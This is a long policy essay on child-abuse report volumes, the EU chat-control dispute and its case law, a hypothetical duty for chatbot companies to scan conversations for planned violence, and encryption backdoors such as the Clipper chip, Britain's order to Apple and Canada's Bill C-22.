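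Police can cope better if someone ranks the reports. Lower Saxony recorded 5,921 NCMEC cases in 2025, of which the BKA had marked 382 as urgent, for reasons such as suspected ongoing abuse (Niedersächsisches Innenministerium, *Cybercrime und Kinderpornografie in Niedersachsen 2025*). But cases not marked as urgent can also involve dangerous people. *Das Problem der Datenflut*, a German news agency report from November 2026, concerns a man suspected of killing a 13-year-old girl. Investigators had begun looking into him over abuse images long before, but the inquiry dragged on.

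Companies and NCMEC also save a great deal of work because the same abuse images circulate repeatedly. Only 48 per cent of the images and 28 per cent of the videos that companies reported in 2025 were unique, and software can recognise the copies once an analyst has labelled the original. Threats typed into chatbots rarely repeat word for word, so reviewers would have to assess nearly every case separately. A mandate that funds detection but not police staff would mostly create a backlog of unreviewed reports.

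### Why companies report too much

Banks provide the longest record of what happens when the law punishes failing to report much more than reporting unnecessarily. The Bank Secrecy Act requires US banks to send the government suspicious-activity reports when they suspect money laundering or other crimes. Banks can be fined for failing to file, while the law protects them from customers' lawsuits over the reports they file. Banks and other financial firms filed about 4.6 million of these reports in the 2023 fiscal year.

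Law enforcement followed up on only about 4 per cent of the suspicious activity reports filed by 19 large banks, according to a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group. The banks wanted lighter reporting duties, so a low figure suited them. Investigators can also search the government's database without telling the bank, so some reports are useful even though the bank never hears about it. Still, few banks would spend money on so many reports if they felt safe using their own judgement about what to report.

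In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), the economist Előd Takáts explained how larger fines for failing to report criminals can lead to fewer successful investigations. A bank knows more about its customers than the government does, so the government can learn from whom the bank chooses to report. If the fines are too high, the bank reports nearly everyone who looks slightly suspicious, and the government can no longer tell which reports the bank takes seriously. Takáts suggested lowering the fines or charging banks a fee for each report, so that they would have a reason to hold back the weakest ones.

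Online platforms face similar incentives. According to Techdirt, Grossman and colleagues predicted that companies would over-report out of caution, because missing something can bring criminal penalties and ruin their reputation. After the US reporting duty expanded in 2024, reports of child sex trafficking rose by 323 per cent in a year and reports of online enticement by 158 per cent. NCMEC believes the trafficking figures now give a more realistic picture of the crime. That may well be true, but defensive reporting would produce the same increase, so we can't tell from the totals which explanation is right.

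Charging chatbot companies a fee for each report would be a crude remedy, since it might discourage a small company from reporting a real threat. A legislature could instead fine companies that repeatedly send reports without human review, though companies would still fear bad publicity after a shooting.

### Rescues and arrests

Police and child-protection organisations credit these reports with rescuing children. Their argument doesn't depend on high precision, because one tip that leads officers to a child being abused may justify many that lead nowhere. In 2025 NCMEC escalated more than 53,000 reports, about one in 400, as urgent or involving a child in imminent danger. More than 800 of the enticement reports concerned an offender who had travelled to meet a child. Grossman and colleagues, despite their criticisms, also found the CyberTipline enormously valuable for rescuing children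 and prosecuting offenders.

According to Münch, 75 per cent of the BKA's leads result in a suspect being identified. An identified suspect isn't necessarily guilty, but the figure is much higher than one might expect from the share of tips that don't involve a crime.

There is much less evidence about final outcomes. EU countries told the European Commission that they had identified 22,473 child victims in 2024. Germany accounted for 19,344 of them, and its figure includes abuse that had no connection with the internet. Austria counted only children identified through NCMEC reports, and it found six in a year when it received 18,276 reports. Austria's figure suggests that reports lead to far fewer identified victims than the EU total might imply.

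Convictions are just as hard to trace. Only Estonia and Sweden confirmed that their figures covered convictions resulting from NCMEC reports alone. Estonia had 13 such convictions in 2023 and Sweden had 95. Courts may convict someone years after a tip, so dividing one year's convictions by that year's reports would not give a success rate.

The Commission concluded that it could not calculate how many children the reports had helped to identify, but inferred that the number was significant. It found "no indications" that the interim rules were disproportionate, while admitting that the data were insufficient for a definitive answer, so this finding offers little reassurance. The Commission also argued that requiring a certain number of rescued children would be an inappropriate test, given how badly abuse damages a child's life. That objection is fair, but governments still need to know whether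 spending money on more reports would save more children than spending it on investigators.

Counts of victims can also include mistakes. NCMEC alerted the authorities to more than 4,260 potential new victims in 2021, and according to the *New York Times* they included the boy whose father had photographed him for the doctor.

The BKA had warned that tips would fall drastically if the interim rules lapsed. When the rules lapsed in April 2026, tips declined only slightly, and the BKA said it could not link the decline to the change, Meister reports. Opponents took this as proof that the rules were unnecessary. But Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap had announced that they would keep scanning, so the small decline shows little about what would happen if scanning stopped.

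Legislators could collect better evidence from the first day of a chatbot mandate. Police would record whether each report led to a visit, an arrest, medical help or nothing, and whether they found a weapon or any preparation for an attack. They would send the result to the company, because it otherwise has no way to learn which of its reports were wrong.

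## Who may order scanning, and of whom? The EU dispute over chat control

Better statistics could show what scanning achieves, but not whether a legislature may order searches of people nobody suspects. The European Union has argued about that question since 11 May 2022, when the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the regulation on child sexual abuse known as chat control.

### The 2022 proposal

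The Commission wanted every hosting and messaging service to assess the risk that people would use it to share abuse images or groom children. The service would then have to reduce that risk, for example by making it harder for adult strangers to contact children. If a significant risk remained, a national authority could ask a court or an independent administrative body for a detection order, which would require the service to search its users' content. An order could last up to two years, or one year if it concerned grooming.

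An order could cover known abuse images, new ones, grooming, or all three. Hash matching would be enough for known images, but the other two would require classifiers. Grooming orders would apply only to conversations that included a child, so the service would also have to work out which of its users were children.

A new agency, the EU Centre, would supply hashes and other indicators, offer free detection software and check companies' reports. It would discard obviously unfounded reports and pass the rest to Europol and national police.

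Whoever issued an order had to weigh its benefits against the rights of everyone affected, and the company could challenge it in court. But these safeguards applied to the service as a whole, not to individual users, so if enough people had shared abuse images on a messaging app, an order could make the company search everyone else's messages too.

The Commission's main argument was that voluntary scanning was patchy. It said a single company had filed up to 95 per cent of the reports in 2020. Any company could also stop scanning whenever it liked. Under the proposal, a public body would decide whether a company had to scan and would have to give reasons.

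The proposal did not prescribe any technology, and its preamble praised end-to-end encryption, but it did not exempt encrypted services from detection orders. A company that cannot read messages cannot search them on its servers, so ARTICLE 19's *Joint statement on the dangers of the EU's proposed regulation* (2022) called the requirement "fundamentally incompatible" with such services. A company that received an order would have had to scan messages on users' phones, give up end-to-end encryption or leave the EU. The Commission had a reason to include these services, since an exemption would have let any company escape an order by encrypting its messages.

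### Parliament and the governments swap places

The European Parliament settled its position in November 2023. It accepted detection orders only as a last resort, for a limited time, and against users whom there were reasonable grounds to suspect, and it wanted a judge to approve each one. It also excluded end-to-end encrypted messages.

The member states' governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, took two years longer. A July 2025 draft limited compulsory scanning to images and web links, according to Help Net Security's *Nearly 500 researchers urge EU to rethink controversial CSAM scanning proposal*, but still failed to win enough support. On 26 November 2025 the Council approved a mandate that would permanently allow, but not require, companies to scan.

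As a result, Parliament, the institution most worried about surveillance, now defends compulsory scanning, while most governments oppose it (Meister, 2026, *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*). Parliament takes this position because its scanning orders would require a judge's approval and a suspect, whereas a company scanning voluntarily needs neither. A voluntary system can therefore subject users to much more scanning than a compulsory one.

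Meister reports that France and Hungary want the broadest possible voluntary scanning, while Italy, Poland and Austria remain critical of any scanning by companies. Italy feared that governments would extend scanning to other crimes, according to a leaked memo cited by Breyer, a former Pirate Party MEP who campaigns against the regulation.

### The exception that expired and came back

On 21 December 2020, a change in EU telecoms law extended the ePrivacy Directive, which protects the confidentiality of communications, to messaging apps and webmail. Companies have since needed legal permission to scan messages on these services voluntarily. In 2021 the EU passed a temporary exception for detecting child sexual abuse, and in 2024 extended it to 3 April 2026.

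In December 2025 the Commission proposed extending the ePrivacy exception for another two years. In February EDRi reminded MEPs in *We say no to Big Tech mass snooping on our messages!* (2026) that Parliament had wanted the exception to "elapse permanently" after its first extension. Talks collapsed on 16 March. The Council wanted to extend the exception unchanged, but MEPs insisted on changing its scope, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail* (2026).

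Parliament's final vote on 26 March confirmed that the exception would expire. That day, MEPs voted by a majority of one to reject automated assessment of previously unknown material, according to a post by Breyer included in a later update to *EU Council Approves New "Chat Control" Mandate* (Tsai, 2025).

Europol's director, Catherine de Bolle, expressed grave concerns about the effect on investigations. Child-protection groups warned of consequences "from day one" in the *Joint Statement Calling for a Durable Legal Framework to Protect Children* (2026), published by the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes abuse images. But several large companies kept scanning after the deadline, and Meister describes this scanning as illegal.

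The exception returned in July through what Rudl's *Freiwillige Chatkontrolle geht mit Verfahrenstrick durch* (2026) calls a procedural trick by Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola. The July vote was a second reading, when Parliament can reject or amend the Council's text only with a majority of all its members, so every absent MEP helps the Council. Opponents still won an amendment excluding end-to-end encrypted messages. The Council accepted the amended text, according to CADE's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection* (2026), and it became Regulation (EU) 2026/1881, valid until 3 April 2028.

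The regulation lets companies look for known images, new images and grooming in anyone's unencrypted messages. They must use the least intrusive technology available, tell users about the scanning and publish their error rates. An employee must confirm any new image or suspected grooming before the company reports it. Software that scans text may detect suspicious patterns but must not be able to "deduce the substance of the content", according to the European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from the ePrivacy directive* (2026).

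Even a company that meets these conditions may face legal trouble. The regulation lifts the ePrivacy ban but expressly provides no legal ground for processing the data under the GDPR, the EU's general data-protection law. The company has to find that ground in the GDPR itself. In August, Rath (2026) reported in *Streit um Chatkontrolle* that an almost forgotten lawsuit against the scanning of unencrypted messages might now succeed.

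### The negotiations in autumn 2026

The Commission, Parliament and Council are still negotiating the permanent law in "trilogues", meetings at which they try to merge their versions. By June they had provisionally agreed to exclude encrypted content. At the sixth political round, on 29 September, they agreed on the EU Centre's tasks but not on private messages, according to *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (Rudl, 2026). They disagreed much less about public content, which the Centre would be able to search on its own initiative.

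For private content, Ireland, which holds the Council's rotating presidency, suggested "search plans". German government negotiators did not know what the term meant and rejected the idea beforehand. In a search plan, a company would apparently describe its detection technology and its precautions against errors. The plan could target "specific parts" of a service or, where possible, individual users. That wording leaves a large loophole, because a company could treat its entire private chat function as one part. The Council worried that narrower searches would find fewer abuse images than companies find now.

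Afterwards Breyer (2026), in *Chat Control 2.0 Trilogue Update*, celebrated the failure of a "dirty deal" to legalise mass scanning permanently. Governments saw Parliament as the obstacle. Its lead negotiator, the Spanish conservative Javier Zarzalejos, had reached compromises with the Council that the other political groups would not support. According to a German diplomatic cable of 18 November, the Irish presidency called those groups' negotiators "hardline" and considered approaching the groups' leaders instead. Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, reports that the presidency denied having contacted the leaders.

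The table shows the main positions.

| | Who decides to scan | Whose content | What the software may look for | End-to-end encrypted messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2022 | A court or independent authority | All users of a service, or of part of it | Known images, new images, grooming | Included |
| Parliament, autumn 2026 | A judge | Specific suspects; whether to allow groups is disputed | Known images only | Excluded |
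| Council, autumn 2026 | The company | Any user | At least nine governments want all three; some want known images only | Provisionally excluded, now in doubt |
| Interim regulation, to April 2028 | The company | Any user | Known images, new images, grooming | Excluded |

The doubt in the third row is new. According to *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026), a document leaked on 1 December shows the Irish presidency proposing to drop the explicit protection of encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could allow companies to scan messages on the phone before encryption. That would bring back the most disputed part of the 2022 proposal, though only as an option for companies.

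The member states' ambassadors met on 2 December to discuss a mandate for the next round of talks, set for 8 December. One idea under discussion would combine permanent voluntary scanning with broader detection orders. Konstantin Macher of Digitale Gesellschaft, a German civil-liberties group, called the idea laughable because the dispute was about choosing between mass surveillance and targeted measures, and the combination would bring both. If the talks fail, the interim regulation continues until April 2028.

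### The case for scanning without suspicion

Supporters of general scanning object to requiring prior suspicion because police often learn about an offender only when a company finds an image in his messages. Before then, nobody has a reason to ask a judge to approve a search of his account. Children rarely report abuse themselves, particularly when the abuser is a relative, so a match may be the first sign of abuse. A system limited to known suspects would miss many of these cases.

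They also argue that matching known images intrudes very little on anyone else. The Internet Watch Foundation wrote in November 2025 that the technology was effective, already in use and privacy-preserving, according to anoni.net's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). A coalition of children's-rights groups wants a permanent legal basis for detecting every form of abuse, including grooming. France and Hungary have made grooming a red line in the negotiations. Detecting grooming early might prevent abuse, whereas a known image records abuse that has already happened.

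Some of the evidence governments cited in November is less relevant. Spain's representative pointed out that civil-society groups had found more than 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok. If outsiders could find them, the videos were presumably visible to other users, and there is little dispute about scanning public content. The Commission's representative argued more persuasively that legal uncertainty keeps some companies from searching across the whole EU.

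Meister reports that the governments also have "clear doubts" about the practicality of Parliament's alternative because investigators already have other powers against suspects. For instance, the police can demand a suspect's data from the company and examine it themselves. If those powers are enough, Parliament's detection orders would add little, and in practice its position would mean less detection than today.

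### The scientists' letters

Researchers in cryptography and security have objected to the plans in five open letters since July 2023, each about a different draft. Nearly 500 people signed the September 2025 letter, which opposed compulsory scanning on devices. When the governments turned to voluntary scanning two months later, 18 researchers criticized that too, as heise's *Cybersecurity Experts* reported.

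The latest letter had 594 signatories on 1 December 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *Nearly 600 researchers urge EU to reject 'Chat Control' proposal* (2026), and more than 650 a day later. The signatories begin with technical objections, calling perceptual hashing "considerably less precise and secure than originally claimed" and warning that attackers can produce false matches against innocent people. They argue that even an error rate of a few per cent would send the private data of millions of people to companies and authorities for review. They compare scanning to a camera in every living room that looks for domestic disputes and forwards the footage to the police.

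The scientists and security experts also expect less democratic governments to misuse the system. *Más de 650 científicos y expertos en seguridad advierten de los peligros* (Alvy, 2026) quotes their example of a government detecting, in real time, memes that criticise it. Teenagers who send each other intimate pictures would feel watched at an age when such experimentation is normal.

The argument about errors applies much more to classifiers than to hash matching. So does the living-room comparison, because grooming detectors analyse what people write to each other.

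Child-protection experts have contested the letters in detail. The 2023 letter compared client-side scanning to spyware that gives attackers easy access to a device. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *EU academic letter response* calls this "completely false and misleading", because scanning software does not in itself let anyone into a phone. It adds that Apple already analyses photos on the device to detect nudity. Both points are narrowly correct, but Apple's feature does not report anyone.

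The December signatories support Parliament's position that searches of private messages should be limited to suspects identified by a judicial authority, and never cover a whole service or region. They still dispute how well the software works, but their conclusion doesn't depend on it, because a perfect detector would search just as many people who aren't under suspicion. In the negotiations, too, the institutions have mostly stopped arguing about whether detection is technically possible and now argue about whether suspicion has to come first.

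### The European legal test

Articles 7 and 8 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protect private communications and personal data. Under Article 52(1), any limit on these rights must have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right, serve a recognised public interest, and be necessary and proportionate. The preamble to the interim regulation states that even voluntary scanning interferes with both rights for all users, so the fact that companies chose to scan is not enough to justify it.

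In *Schrems* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice held that a law giving public authorities general access to the content of electronic communications compromises the essence of the right to private life, meaning the part of the right that no benefit can outweigh. Supporters of scanning can reply that the authorities never get such access, because software examines the messages and the police see only those that a company reports. Opponents answer that the search itself is the intrusion, regardless of who runs it.

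According to Meister, the Council's own lawyers agree with opponents that scanning communications without suspicion is unlawful, and they rejected a compromise draft in 2026 because it still involved a general search of private communications. They see no problem with voluntary scanning of public content. Their view deserves particular weight because they advise the governments that want the scanning. Markéta Gregorová, who negotiates for Parliament's Green group, also predicts that a law permitting mass surveillance would not survive in court.

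The EU's data-protection authorities were mainly concerned about proportionality. In Joint Opinion 4/2022, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor warned that the Commission's proposal could lead to general scanning of almost every kind of electronic communication. They concluded that searching private messages for new abuse images and grooming went beyond what was necessary and proportionate, because the methods are intrusive and rely on probabilities. They also found the conditions for issuing orders too vague to keep the searches targeted.

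The closest court ruling is *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), about French rules that made telecoms companies run automated analysis on their customers' traffic and location data to detect possible terrorists. The Court of Justice called this a particularly serious interference because it covered people with no link to terrorism. It allowed such analysis only when a state faces a serious national security threat that is genuine and present or foreseeable. A court or independent body must be able to review the decision, the analysis may last only as long as strictly necessary, and a person must check each positive result before anyone acts on it.

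The ruling poses two problems for chat control. The Court was considering data about messages, such as who contacted whom, and the messages themselves usually reveal more. It also allowed analysis of everybody's data only for national security, and child abuse is a serious crime but not normally a threat to national security.

The Digital Services Act's ban on **general monitoring duties**, carried over from an earlier directive, is a further obstacle. In 2011 the Court of Justice relied on this ban and on fundamental rights when it refused to let a Belgian music-rights society make an internet provider filter all its customers' traffic. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek* (2019), it allowed a court to order Facebook to remove posts identical or equivalent to insults against an Austrian politician, provided the order specified the content closely enough that Facebook did not need to make an independent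 assessment.

That distinction favours scanning for images on a list of known material, which can identify precisely what a company must find, but not scanning for grooming. A new EU law could make an exception to the ban on general monitoring, but it could not override the Charter.

The European Court of Human Rights, which applies the European Convention on Human Rights and is separate from the EU, ruled on decryption in *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024). Russia's security service had ordered the messaging company Telegram to help it decrypt the chats of six terrorism suspects. Telegram replied that it could not do so without weakening encryption for everyone. The judges unanimously found a violation of the right to private life. They held that requiring companies to decrypt end-to-end encrypted messages was disproportionate if they could comply only by weakening encryption for all users, so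 naming the suspects did not make the order lawful.

Supporters of scanning have precedents too. In *K.U. v. Finland* (2008), someone had placed a sexual advertisement in the name of a 12-year-old boy, and Finnish law gave the police no way to make the internet provider identify who had placed it. The European Court of Human Rights found that Finland had failed to protect the child, and that confidentiality must sometimes give way to the prevention of crime. In 2024 the Court of Justice softened its earlier position and allowed states to retain everyone's internet addresses to fight ordinary crime, under strict conditions. But the Finnish police wanted to identify one person after an offence, and an internet address reveals far less than a conversation.

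None of these rulings concerned a company that scans private messages for child abuse, so we can only predict how a court would judge chat control. General scanning for grooming looks least likely to survive a challenge. Matching known images has a better chance, especially if independent bodies control the list and the permission expires. But it is now hard to defend the scanning as temporary, because the first exception dates from 2021 and the current one runs to 2028.

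### A mandate for every chatbot user

A European law requiring AI companies to search every conversation for planned violence would avoid one of chat control's problems, because the companies probably don't need a special exception to the ePrivacy rules to monitor their users. Those rules protect exchanges between people, and an ordinary chatbot conversation involves only one person. EU law therefore gives an email to a friend more protection than the same words typed into ChatGPT. A company might still need an exception if its chatbot takes part in a group chat.

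The Charter would still apply to the mandate, because it also protects private life and personal data. Supporters could argue that the mandate respects the essence of these rights, since the company already processes every conversation in readable form and the police would see only the flagged ones. That is a decent argument, and stronger than the one the Commission had for encrypted messages.

It doesn't resolve the problems raised by *La Quadrature du Net*. The law would cover everyone who uses a chatbot, nearly all of whom have no connection with violence, and it would have no end date. It would also make companies examine the content of conversations to fight ordinary crime. A court would probably reject a permanent version, but might accept an emergency one, such as a law that made companies look for signs of a second attack during the month after a terrorist bombing.

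It would also be hard to reconcile with the limit the Court set in *Glawischnig-Piesczek*, if chatbots count as hosting services. Threats cannot be listed in advance, so the company would have to make the independent assessment that the Court ruled out. Lawmakers could not simply copy the safeguards from the interim regulation either, because those bar software from deducing the substance of a conversation, which it would need to do to distinguish a threat from a passage in a crime novel.

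### A mandate for named suspects

Now suppose a law allows a judge to order an AI company to monitor one man's account for 60 days. A colleague has told the police that he talks about shooting people at work, and the judge finds the evidence credible. The company sends the police only passages about planning an attack. When the order ends, the man learns about it and can complain.

This closely resembles a wiretap and would probably satisfy the Charter if the law limited it to serious crimes. The German Bar Association wants similar conditions for searching private messages: concrete suspicion, a judge's order, individually identified suspects and protection for lawyers' communications. It would also limit searches to known abuse material, a condition that has no equivalent for threats.

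The disadvantage is that somebody has to suspect the man first. On its own, a law of this kind would not have helped in Tumbler Ridge, because the police had not heard about the chats. A legislature could combine it with a duty to report threats that employees have already read and judged serious. The report would give grounds for suspicion, and a judge would decide whether the police could see more. This would work only because OpenAI already monitors its users, and that monitoring is itself general and needs no suspicion.

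Orders against groups are harder to judge. An order covering "everyone who has asked about the layout of this school" would require the company to search all its users' conversations to find out who belongs to the group, even though the order sounds targeted. An order covering a list of accounts that the police already have, such as the members of an extremist forum, would not require that search. A bill should therefore require the suspicion to come from evidence that existed before the search.

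*Podchasov* is relevant if the suspect uses a service that prevents the company from reading conversations. An order that the company could carry out only by weakening the protection for all its users would be hard to defend, even if a judge had approved it and it named only one person. An order that affected only the suspect's account would stand a better chance, if the company could technically comply.

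### How "voluntary" scanning can become expected

The Council's 2025 text expressly imposes no duty to detect anything. It does keep the duties to assess and reduce risk, and authorities can penalise a company that does too little. Critics call this an indirect system of pressure. A commentary that Tsai quotes describes the text as rewarding or penalising services depending on whether they scan.

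The law isn't in force, so nobody can show that this will happen, but it is plausible. A messaging company that rated its service as risky would have to convince a regulator that it was doing enough. It could describe its improved reporting buttons, whose effect is hard to prove, or report, for example, that it had scanned a billion messages and found 4,000 abuse images. After a scandal, its managers would also find it easier to explain why they had scanned than why they hadn't. The company would formally have chosen to scan, and no judge would have examined whether the search was proportionate.

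The same could happen with a chatbot law that never mentions searching. If it requires companies to "take reasonable steps to reduce the risk of violence" and carries large fines, most of them will monitor everyone. Stefan von Raumer, president of the German Bar Association, objects that mass surveillance without suspicion is still incompatible with the rule of law when companies do it voluntarily.

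Legislators can prevent much of this through drafting. A bill could bar regulators from holding a company's refusal to search private conversations against it when they assess its risk or set a fine. It could also treat any official recommendation to search as an order, so that the regulator would first have to go to a judge. Companies could still monitor for their own reasons, such as fear of lawsuits, but a government could no longer obtain a general search by calling it a safety measure.

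## Can built-in access be kept to its intended users? Encryption backdoors

A judge's order to monitor one suspect achieves little if the company can't decrypt his messages. For more than thirty years, governments have asked companies to build in a backdoor that only authorised officials can use. Security researchers mostly reply that nobody can restrict it to those officials. Their evidence comes from a handful of cases, and some support the argument much better than others.

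### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that encrypted telephone calls. US officials feared that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, so the National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly designed an alternative, the Clipper chip, and persuaded AT&T to use it. The chip offered strong encryption, but the government would hold a spare key to every chip, an arrangement called key escrow (Blaze, 2011, *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*).

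Two chips agreed on a session key for the call. Each also sent the other a packet containing its serial number, a copy of the session key that only the sending chip's own key could unlock, and a checksum (a short number for detecting errors). The sending chip encrypted the whole packet with a second key, which all the chips shared.

Police would record the call and use the common key to read the serial number. They would give this number to two escrow agencies, each of which held one share of the chip's key, so neither could rebuild it alone. With both shares, the police could rebuild the chip's key, recover the session key and decrypt the call.

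To stop callers from leaving out the packet, the receiving chip was designed to decrypt only if it received a valid one. But it didn't have the other chip's key, so it couldn't check whether the packet contained the session key. It could only test the checksum, which had 65,536 possible values. Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T, showed in 1994 that a user could generate random packets and try them on his own chip until one passed. The other chip would accept that packet, but the police would find nothing useful in it.

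That June, the US standards agency NIST replied in its *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* that the flaw did not let anyone read users' calls. It also quoted Blaze's admission that the search took 28 minutes, too long for setting up a phone call. It added that anyone who wanted to avoid the police would probably buy a device without escrow. That was a fair reply to Blaze, but it implied that criminals could avoid a system meant to catch them.

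Clipper therefore shows that users can escape an access system, but not that thieves can break into one, because too few people used the chip to test the escrow agencies' security. The government had given up by the end of the 1990s. Blaze thinks that even a flawless version would have failed, since the growing database of keys would have attracted eavesdroppers and the special hardware made encryption expensive just as software was making it almost free.

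### *Keys Under Doormats*

Officials renewed their demands after Apple and Google strengthened their phones' encryption in 2014. Fifteen security researchers, including Blaze, answered them the following year in *Keys Under Doormats*. *Decrypting Bill C-22, Part III* (Lyn, Reardon and Nesbitt, 2026) still cites that paper against Canada's current proposal.

One argument against backdoors to old messages is that they would weaken the protection modern encryption gives against key theft. Messaging apps change their session keys often and delete the old ones, so someone who steals today's keys can't read last year's messages. Such a backdoor would require somebody to keep the old keys, or another way to recover them, for as long as the police might want the messages.

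The paper also argues that access systems are too complicated to secure. They have to work with every app, every update and police forces in many places, and secrecy prevents outsiders from testing them. The paper reports that the NSA found security problems in every wiretap-ready telephone switch submitted to it for testing before military use.

A store of keys that opens millions of conversations is also an unusually valuable target. The researchers point to Greece, where unknown intruders switched on the wiretapping functions in Vodafone's network in 2004 and 2005 and listened to about a hundred people, including the prime minister.

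Finally, the paper raises the question of which governments would get access. If a British developer's app has users in China, the Chinese police may demand the same access as the British police. The company would have to judge which countries respect the rule of law, or find a way to split its product by country even though its users constantly send messages across borders.

None of this proves that every possible design must fail. The researchers asked governments to publish a detailed specification for others to examine, which is a reasonable demand of anyone who says a safe backdoor is possible.

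### Wiretap systems and Salt Typhoon

US telephone networks have had built-in access for three decades, because the 1994 wiretap law, CALEA, requires it. In 2024 investigators found that hackers linked to the Chinese government, a group Microsoft calls Salt Typhoon, had broken into several American phone and internet companies.

That November, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, said in a joint statement that the hackers had stolen customers' call records and the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. The hackers had also copied information that American police had requested under court orders. A foreign intelligence service could use this to learn which of its spies the FBI was watching. In December, US officials advised people to use end-to-end encrypted messaging, which the FBI had criticised for years.

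The public evidence doesn't show that the hackers entered through the wiretap systems. They exploited ordinary weaknesses in network equipment, and would presumably have stolen call records even if CALEA had never existed. But once inside, they found police information that made the break-in more valuable. CALEA doesn't require a phone company to decrypt messages it has no key for, so a backdoor into encrypted messaging would give intruders more than they could get from these networks.

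### Britain's orders to Apple

Advanced Data Protection, Apple's optional end-to-end encryption for iCloud, prevents the company from decrypting most of a customer's data, even under a court order. In early 2025 the British government served Apple with a "technical capability notice", an order under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 to maintain access to customers' data. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) reports that Apple stopped offering the feature in Britain in February 2025.

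Apple withdrew the protection instead of building a backdoor, so there was no backdoor to leak. But British customers, almost none of whom were suspected of a crime, lost a defence against hackers who break into Apple's servers and against other governments that can compel Apple to hand over data.

The first order reportedly covered customers worldwide, and the US government objected. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data. The *Financial Times* reported on 1 October that Britain had issued a second order in September, this one limited to British users.

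Apple's first legal challenge ended after a change of circumstances, according to the judges (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). Apple brought a second in July 2026. Until November the government would neither confirm nor deny that any notice existed, although judges found that "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew, according to *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 19 November the Investigatory Powers Tribunal publicly confirmed that the notice existed. It hasn't decided whether the notice is lawful, and plans a full hearing for the first half of 2027.

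Apple also had to ask Britain's permission to discuss the matter with American officials, according to two members of the US Congress who wrote to the tribunal. Britain let Apple brief the attorney general and the vice-president, but not Congress.

### Canada's Bill C-22

Canada is close to adopting similar powers. Lyn and colleagues explain that Bill C-22 would let the government require "core providers" to build and maintain ways for authorised officials to obtain data. The public safety minister could order any other electronic service to do the same, but Canada Regulatory Review notes that the Intelligence Commissioner must approve each order.

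Public Safety Canada maintains that Bill C-22 requires no backdoors and that a company may refuse to introduce a "systemic vulnerability", according to *Senate committee review of Canada's Bill C-22* (2026). But the bill's definition of that term excludes risks that relate only to people under a warrant. Geist (2026), in *Three Fixes for Lawful Access*, argues that this leaves room to order built-in access. Security researchers doubt the assumption behind the exclusion, which is that a company can weaken a suspect's security without weakening anyone else's.

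On 3 December 2026 the Senate voted 49 to 13 against Senator Yuen Pau Woo's amendment to prevent orders from weakening encryption. Senator Tony Dean said that the amendment would erode police powers and that it was unnecessary because the bill doesn't touch end-to-end encryption. When another senator asked how both could be true, he replied, "I obviously believe it can" (Geist, 2026, *I Obviously Believe It Can*). The two claims may both have been true, because the amendment covered every kind of electronic protection. It could have been unnecessary for end-to-end encryption and still have limited police powers over other kinds of protection.

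The Senate then passed the bill by 58 votes to 6, and it has returned to the House of Commons. The government opposes a Senate amendment requiring the bill's obligations to be necessary and proportionate. Signal, the encrypted messaging app, has told committees in both houses that it would leave Canada rather than compromise its service. If it does, the police will gain no access to its messages and law-abiding Canadians will lose the app. Supporters say the decryption clause follows the American law CALEA, but Geist points out that CALEA excludes electronic messaging services.

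*Surveillance By Design* (Geist, 2026) reports that officials told senators the bill's broad wording also covers AI services and gaming platforms with chat functions. An "electronic service" includes practically any service that creates, stores or processes digital information. The minister, Gary Anandasangaree, called the definition of a provider "deliberately broad". An order under the bill could make an AI company build a way for police with legal authority to obtain a suspect's chats, which is different from a duty to look for dangerous users.

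### What encryption costs the police

Police have lost evidence to encryption. In 2015 the Manhattan district attorney's office reported that over about a year it had been unable to carry out 111 search warrants for smartphones, including in cases of homicide and child sexual abuse. Canadian police argue that they have to investigate online fraud and sex crimes under a law written for telephone wiretaps (Reevely, 2026, *Senators vote to rein in the Liberals’ lawful-access bill*).

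National figures are less reliable. The FBI, which sought a court order in 2016 to make Apple help unlock a gunman's phone, later said it had failed to open 7,775 devices in one year. In 2018 it admitted it had counted some devices more than once, and the *Washington Post* put the true number between 1,000 and 2,000. Neither figure shows how many investigations failed because of a locked phone.

Opponents of backdoors also use weak statistics. Blaze cites the official US wiretap report for 2010, in which investigators encountered encryption in 6 of 3,194 cases and still got the evidence every time. But popular messaging apps did not yet use end-to-end encryption by default, and the report couldn't include wiretaps that investigators never requested because they expected them to be useless.

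Blaze argues that police can adapt by hacking a suspect's device, where messages are readable. French investigators did this on a large scale in 2020, when they infected phones on EncroChat, an encrypted network popular with criminals. The operation had led to more than 6,500 arrests by 2023, according to Europol. Hacking phones is expensive, which discourages police from doing it to everyone, but relying on it gives them a reason to keep security flaws secret instead of having companies fix them.

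### The "ghost user" and other narrow designs

Levy and Robinson, the British officials who later defended scanning for abuse images, suggested a narrower kind of access in a 2018 essay for Lawfare. In an encrypted group chat, the service tells each phone which other phones belong to the group, and each message goes to all of them. The service could therefore silently add the police to a suspect's chat. The messages would still be end-to-end encrypted, but the police would receive them and be able to read them. Critics called this hidden participant a "ghost user".

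This design has no central store of keys, like Clipper's database, for thieves to steal. It also gives the police no automatic access to old messages. According to Martin, Levy and Robinson accepted that the details of any such scheme would probably become public, but did not expect criminals to simply switch services.

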